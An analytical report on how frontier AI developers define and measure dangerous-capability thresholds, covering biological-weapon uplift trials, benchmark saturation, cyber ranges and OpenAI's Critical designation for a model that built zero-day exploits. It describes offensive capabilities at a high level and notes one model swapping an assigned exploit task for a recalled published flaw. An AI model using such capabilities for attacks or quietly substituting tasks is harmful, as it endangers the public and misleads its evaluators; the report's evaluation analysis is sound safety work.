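A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways, one of which is by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns a team that lacks the top expert. A model that helped only the few hundred leading specialists, by letting them design something none of them could design alone, would fit OpenAI's wording better than Anthropic's.

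### What changed in May 2026

Anthropic introduced this wording on May 26, 2026, in a revision that changed every variable in the threshold. Its first version of a threshold above CB-1, from March 2025, covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. By the April 2026 edition, Anthropic had replaced the state programmes with "threat actors" and given expert-backed teams as the example.

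| | April 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ability | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Baseline | Not stated | Best AI models of 2023 |
| How much | "Significantly help" | Replace one of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists |
| Towards what harm | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do damage far beyond COVID-19 | Designing and deploying novel weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

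The change to a smaller harm lowers the threshold, but the change in how much help the model must provide probably raises it, because a model could save a team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist.

The April and May thresholds can apply to different models, so the revision neither simply tightened nor simply loosened the standard. A model that greatly speeds up work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19 but cannot replace a specialist would cross only the April threshold. A model that can replace a specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would cross only the May threshold.

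In its changelog, Anthropic gives one reason for the new wording, to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording fits a threat model better because it ties the threshold to a particular bottleneck, while the old wording referred to help in general. But Anthropic doesn't explain why it lowered the level of harm from "far beyond" COVID-19, or which models the old wording would have judged wrongly. By contrast, when it revised its threshold for automated AI research in July, it described the problem case at some length.

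### Google DeepMind's lower line

To set a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are similar but cover less severe harms. It has set two TCLs so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness (which concerns loss of control), but none for cyberattacks or manipulation.

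The CBRN level keeps the actors, reference scenarios and baseline of the corresponding CCL, but lowers the harm from "severe" to "significant but not severe". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company post with an update for the April edition, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say the purpose is to notice less extreme risks sooner.

Google DeepMind already had alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below each CCL in case a model reaches the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the threshold. A TCL marks a danger in its own right, so reaching it leads to mitigations and an assessment of the residual risk. At a CCL, the company also has to produce a safety case.

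The CBRN TCL should work as an earlier warning too, because a model could probably help with a smaller attack before it could help with a mass-casualty one. But if the same laboratory skill is the bottleneck for both attacks, a model could reach both levels at the same time.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, welcomes the new levels but points out that the company never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Without a figure, it is unclear whether an attack that killed 200 people would count as significant or severe. The review treats the size of the harm as the only difference between the two CBRN levels, but the description of likelihood also changes, from "additional expected harm" to "material risk". Google DeepMind doesn't explain that change either.

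### Who decides what "significantly" means?

Critics of the frameworks object that such wording lets a company set the threshold wherever it wants. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people had the necessary background, that would be the difference between 100 potential attackers and a million.

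Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide whether a developer's argument is adequate.

Their defence is that precise tests become outdated, and Anthropic's experience supports this. Its 2023 policy relied on evaluations chosen in advance and set specific testing rules, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic dropped these rules and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It had found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the risk justified, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board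 to approve each one beforehand.

Anthropic had also used an early form of autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but later decided that this level of ability did not justify them. Following the policy to the letter would have meant paying for protections the company considered unnecessary. Anthropic therefore had a financial interest in deciding that they were unnecessary.

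The history is a good reason not to write a particular test into a framework, but a much weaker reason to leave ordinary quantities undefined. Anthropic included "hundreds" of specialists, "millions of dollars" and a 2023 baseline in CB-2 without naming any test, and better models will not make those figures obsolete. It could do the same for CB-1, which still uses "significantly help" without a baseline. Google DeepMind could give a number of deaths for "severe", and OpenAI could give a share of novices.

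Developers could also publish the test scores they use as thresholds, if they dated them. OpenAI already chooses "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level, but its framework doesn't list them. If OpenAI published the current scores before each round of testing, it could still overrule them or replace them later, but outsiders would know when it had done so.

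Thresholds with numbers can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's most numerical threshold, for automated AI research, includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company revised it in both April and July 2026 and admits that it has been hard to put into practice. Vague wording can also allow caution. OpenAI, for example, reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But readers can compare the versions of Anthropic's numerical threshold and judge whether each change was justified, whereas a company can change what it means by "significantly" without publishing anything.

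### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which gives the company a chance to revisit the framework's wording. Critical is the top level, so once a model reaches it, the framework has no higher threshold to distinguish that model from a more capable successor.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It also wanted the framework to better reflect the abilities of future models. It gave no date and did not commit to new definitions of High and Critical.

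OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to the Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework came out almost three months before the promise of a successor, and OpenAI (2026) at the time still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On November 18 the company published an account of its safeguards from training to release, apparently without a new edition of the Preparedness Framework.

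In the April 2025 edition of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

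## Measuring help with biological and chemical weapons

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold such as CB-1 or High, a developer needs to measure uplift. Nobody can do that with real attackers and real weapons, so developers use substitutes, and the cheaper ones leave out more of what a real attack involves.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Ask the model exam questions and compare its score with experts' scores | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
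| Long-form task | Have the model plan a large piece of work, then grade it against a rubric | Human users, and whether the plan would work |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists spend days seeking dangerous help from the model and rate what they get | A group without the model |
| Controlled trial on paper | Compare written plans by people with and without the model | Materials and hands-on work |
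| Laboratory trial | Compare laboratory work by people with and without the model | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, a real attacker's persistence |

Most of this testing concerns biology. In May 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied partly on British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

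The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a widely used knowledge test. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets a question right only if it picks every correct answer and no wrong ones. Human experts average 22.1%. A model's score is poor evidence of how much it would help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write these questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the model's answer is wrong.

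Long-form tasks come closer to real work because the model has to get many linked steps right, but the score depends on the rubric. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one virology task, slightly below the 0.81 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't conclude that the new model was less capable, because its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earn points on the rubric.

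Red-teamers can follow up on weak answers and look for points where a model's help would be inadequate for an attacker, but their ratings can differ widely. Anthropic asks its experts to rate a model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 in 2026, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. The experts had also helped write the attack scenarios they rated, so the model's contribution is hard to separate from their own.

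Only the two kinds of controlled trial measure uplift directly, because they have a comparison group. These trials are slow and expensive, and few developers had run one by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial to test whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. That level of help was then the threshold for Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, and the threshold is now called CB-1. Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups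 also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the main steps.

| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Under Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of five or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

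The numbers support that caution. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.8, and a difference of 2.5 points is small compared with a reported spread of 13 points in groups of at most ten people. The upper bar was impossible to reach, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative bar was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore help to clear a model, but it couldn't have shown that a model had crossed the upper bar.

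It is also unclear how much a better written plan would help an attacker. All the participants' plans, including those written with Opus 4, contained critical failures. Anthropic calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for reality because they leave out access to materials and tacit knowledge. It still applied similar thresholds, to be conservative.

The other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results:

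- **Knowledge of biological weapons:** Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions. Anthropic's bar was 27, and the previous model had managed 18. Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.
- **Long-form virology:** Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on another, on measures that allowed it five attempts. Anthropic treated anything below 0.5 as ruling out the need for ASL-3 and anything above 0.8 as a sign that a model needed it.
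- **Red-teaming:** Deloitte's specialists found substantially more risk in certain parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Under the rules then in force, this was enough for Anthropic to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic could still show this for Sonnet 4, although the trial used an early version that was probably less capable than the final one.

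Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had expected that it might soon have to activate them, and it wanted to develop and refine them before they were essential. It also kept the option of relaxing them if later tests cleared the model. If the protections proved unnecessary, Anthropic would therefore have spent some money and blocked some questions from legitimate users, while waiting for proof could have left a dangerous model poorly protected.

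The decision is weak evidence of how dangerous Opus 4 was. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this question within weeks of the release, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. More than a year later, Anthropic said that Opus 4 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The model may still have been able to help a novice, who has more to learn from it.

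OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons, despite having no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

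### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested how novices perform when they have to do laboratory work instead of planning it. Between June and August 2025, they ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

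The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it in gene therapy. Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. They also provided a stock list that included materials the participants didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

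The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

This result is no evidence that the models helped, and only weak evidence that they didn't. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

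The trial was too small because the work turned out to be harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached 21 of them.

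To use this extra information, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% chance it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the planned one proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

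The figure of 1.42 is for one task, but an attacker has to complete several. If the same ratio held independently for three tasks, the chance of completing all three would be multiplied by 1.42³, or about 2.9. At the upper end of the interval, it would be multiplied by about 18. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), which shows no sign of such compounding. Still, the per-task figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's bar of 2.8 times, which was for a whole plan.

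The AI group could use Claude Opus 4, the model that had raised scores on written plans two and a half times. The two trials measured different things, since Anthropic gave credit for partly correct plans and Hong and colleagues counted finished work. But the records of how people used the models suggest some reasons for the gap:

- The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task.
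- Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.
- People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.
- Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video conveys hand technique better than text does.

Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

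### Why the result doesn't settle the danger

The trial may overstate the danger in some ways. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or set up a workplace. They also did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The researchers had simplified some of the tasks, especially the DNA assembly.

In other ways, the study may understate the danger. The participants were paid volunteers with a fixed schedule and four hours of training in using language models, and they were not allowed to study the techniques at home. A determined attacker could practise for a year and learn to get better answers from the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with additional tools built around the models.

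The models were also from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and biology-specific systems have since reduced some of the errors that held the participants back. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models of 2026 are dangerous. The participants were novices, so the result also doesn't bear directly on Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns expert teams.

The most useful finding for developers is that almost nobody using the models in the trial finished the core tasks, even though the models had done very well on biology tests. A developer that relies on test scores alone will probably overestimate how much its model helps beginners.

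### When models pass the tests

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Developers release new models faster than that, so they need quicker tests. Most quick tests work by ruling danger out. A model can't supply knowledge it lacks, but we learn much less from finding that it has the knowledge an attack requires, because the attack also requires other things.

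Such a test becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Dangerous models pass the test 95% of the time, and harmless ones pass it 30% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to under 2%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 44%. A few years later, harmless models have also learned the material and pass 95% of the time. The chance now stays at 20% whatever the result, so the developer learns nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

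Researchers call such a test saturated. The Virology Capabilities Test was saturated for Anthropic's models by May 2025, when even Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored above the experts' average. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1, more than two and a half times that average. The long-form virology tasks later became saturated too. In 2025, Anthropic treated a score above 0.8 on these tasks as a sign that a model needed ASL-3. By 2026, it described the same score as a "benchmark of notable capability", and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it on both tasks.

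A test can also lose its value before models do well on it. SecureBio built one to test whether models could design DNA that would get past screening by the companies that sell it. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic plans to drop the test from future system cards. The automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that wouldn't, and Anthropic doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would be biologically viable. Between June and September, Anthropic had also raised the threshold for "high concern" on this test from one pathogen to all ten.

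For CB-1, Anthropic has replaced the rule-out tests with a default. It treats each new leading model as having the capability because it treated earlier, weaker models that way. In September 2026, it still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crossed the threshold. The default is a reasonable way to choose protections, because they are already running and a more precise answer wouldn't change them. Anthropic says that in such cases it may analyse the threshold in less detail. But the default also means that Anthropic has never established by measurement that a model crossed CB-1, and it now has less reason to find out how much its models help novices.

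### The harder judgement about novel weapons

Anthropic still has to decide whether a model reaches CB-2, the threshold at which it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists in novel weapons. In May 2025 this was easy to judge, because Opus 4 seemed far from the equivalent threshold at the time and the expert who tested it found it no more useful than its predecessor. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 also fell short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

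The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with a generalist outscored all the pairs with a specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

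If a generalist with the model can match a specialist, the model may be replacing the specialist's knowledge, which is what CB-2 is about. But with only six pairs, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five even if all the pairs had been equally good. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist pair beat one specialist pair on every measure. Together, the two exercises suggest that the model removes much of the gap between generalists and specialists on this kind of task. They don't show that it would do the same for a weapon, where a team must also make the design work.

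Anthropic also ran trials on the dangerous task itself. In one, ten chemists worked independently, seven with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better. In another, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

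In 2025, Anthropic found that models scored highly on some biology tasks by looking up published results or recalling them from training. It therefore turned to problems that models could not have seen before for its automated tests. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data on harmless sequences and compared the models with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. On average, Mythos 5 did better than 75% of them at designing new sequences and better than 90% at predicting how well sequences would work. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing a novel weapon, so the test will eventually have the same problem as the virology exam.

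Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short because of two weaknesses. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and its strategic judgement was poor. It went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them, and it failed to account for how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic couldn't build and test the designs, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked.

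The conclusion depends heavily on the word "replace". Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. Under the threshold's April wording, that finding might have counted towards crossing it if the weapon was destructive enough. Anthropic evidently didn't find the formal result reassuring, because it still restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities.

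| Claude model | Date | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but near the border |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |

By September, Anthropic called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for models of this class, and it relied mainly on reports from experts who had worked with the models. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The experts also found new faults. For example, the model sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, which only someone who knows the field would catch, although it almost never invented references.

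An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The decision may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the chemical scenarios. Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. The reviewers also suspect that the model could have done better on the sequence-design test, and they estimate that the human participants had resources worth two to ten times as much as the model's.

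The criticism about the number of experts is fair, since one chemist's rating of 0 is a third of the chemical panel's ratings. More experts would narrow that uncertainty, but they would still be judging designs that nobody can safely build. Another problem, which the reviewers don't raise, is that the red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. Those weaknesses are the main reason for the verdict, so the released model may be closer to CB-2 than the experts' reports suggest. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence.

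Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 justifies its CB-2 verdict largely on the grounds that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. If the experts underrated Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may have underrated Opus 5.5 too.

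## Measuring the ability to attack computer systems

In cybersecurity, unlike in biology, testers can let the model carry out the attack. They put real software or a small network in a sealed environment, tell the model to break in, and have a program check whether it succeeded. The result is much less ambiguous than an expert's rating of a written plan. But success in a test environment doesn't show that the model could break into a network whose owners are watching for intruders.

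### Puzzles and real software

In the simplest tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, testers hide a piece of text in a program with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

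Each exercise isolates a few technical skills and has a solution that somebody prepared in advance. A real attacker has to choose a target without knowing whether it has a usable flaw, then combine many steps without being noticed.

Other tests use flaws from real software. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Exploitation is easier to score, because testers can give the model a known flaw and check how much control it gains over the program. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

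Epoch AI found no comparable test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models weren't already scoring near the maximum, so it looked at real-world data. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level that month and 3.6 times in May.

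The increase doesn't show how much better the model was, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools. Curl is a single, unusually hard case, but it shows that the number of flaws a model finds depends partly on how many are left.

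Models can also do well on tests of real software by recalling published flaws. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

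### A network attack in 32 steps

Testers build cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine its skills. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to work through from one machine to the next. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

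Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

Ten attempts are so few that, if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the later version's favour almost one time in five. But the later version also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that range before. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that the model had improved.

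A small gain in reliability can greatly increase how often a model finishes a long task. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends an attempt, a model needs to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. Improving by about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the number of complete attacks. Under these assumptions, the first version of Mythos Preview would have completed about 18 steps per attempt on average. It averaged 22, so the later steps were probably harder for it than the early ones.

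AISI starts the model inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in. The range also has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The test may understate what models can do because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might get further.

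### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability on self-contained tasks similar to the capture-the-flag exercises.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but it couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

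If a 16-minute horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach eight hours in about 23 months. But within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI has only six such tasks, and the longest takes 12 hours, so it can no longer measure the best models' horizons with much precision.

Several choices affect the estimates. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without that limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure does not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's data on general software tasks.

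The doubling time is good evidence that models are quickly getting better at this kind of task. But a developer can't determine from it when a model will cross a threshold such as OpenAI's, which refers to defended targets.

### OpenAI's precautionary High

A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity by automating either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm by either route and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test for each skill.

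| Test | Skill | How OpenAI counts success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Finding and exploiting flaws | At least one success in 12 attempts | Equal | Equal |
| CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | Consistency | Average success on a single attempt | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, 15 simulated networks | Attacks from start to finish | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

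GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. Its clearest improvement was on the simulated networks, where it solved 12 of the 15 scenarios and its predecessor solved eight. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, but the two models' scores on the consistency test differ by about one problem out of 34.

OpenAI counts a success on the ranges if at least one of 16 attempts works, so a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of being counted as successful. This measure is sensible if an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences, but it overstates the danger if the first failure alerts the defenders. CVE-Bench partly compensates by scoring single attempts, though it covers only web applications.

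Like most quick biology tests, these can only rule danger out, and OpenAI calls success on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. There was also evidence against High, since GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario that required evading detection software and solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of long attacks.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI nevertheless treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated that way, because it could not rule out that the model had the abilities that define that level. The decision was reasonable, since the tests could no longer rule out the danger and OpenAI had no better ones. But it didn't establish that the model could carry out such attacks on defended targets.

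### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra six months later. On August 7, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies the definition from the company's 2025 framework. To reach the Critical level, a model must be able either to build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to run novel attacks on well-defended targets when given a high-level goal.

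On September 1, OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Its explanation is mostly about zero-day exploits. The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research.

Astra discovered several previously unknown flaws in the browser and, after 29 hours, produced a working attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it did so in another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in the operating system and, within 12 hours, used one of them to turn an ordinary user's access into full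 control.

This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the targets were real and Astra could not have looked up the flaws. It clearly shows that Astra can develop serious zero-day exploits without expert guidance. It is less clear that Astra can do so in "many" systems, because the evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, although each runs on a great many computers. OpenAI also gave Astra the source code and let it use up to 64 helper agents at once, advantages an attacker might not have for every target.

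Irregular's tests covered more systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

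Irregular's results support "many" but weaken the case for "well-defended", while OpenAI's expert tests do the reverse. OpenAI could have waited for a test that settled both points. Astra had already broken into the official version of a hardened browser, so a strict reading of "many" would have been a poor reason to classify it as only High.

OpenAI's measurements also became outdated between the two decisions. By September, it had stopped using the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on CyScenarioBench in February, but Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once.

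### Splitting the release

In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities available by default to all logged-in users, with monitoring. Only people who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

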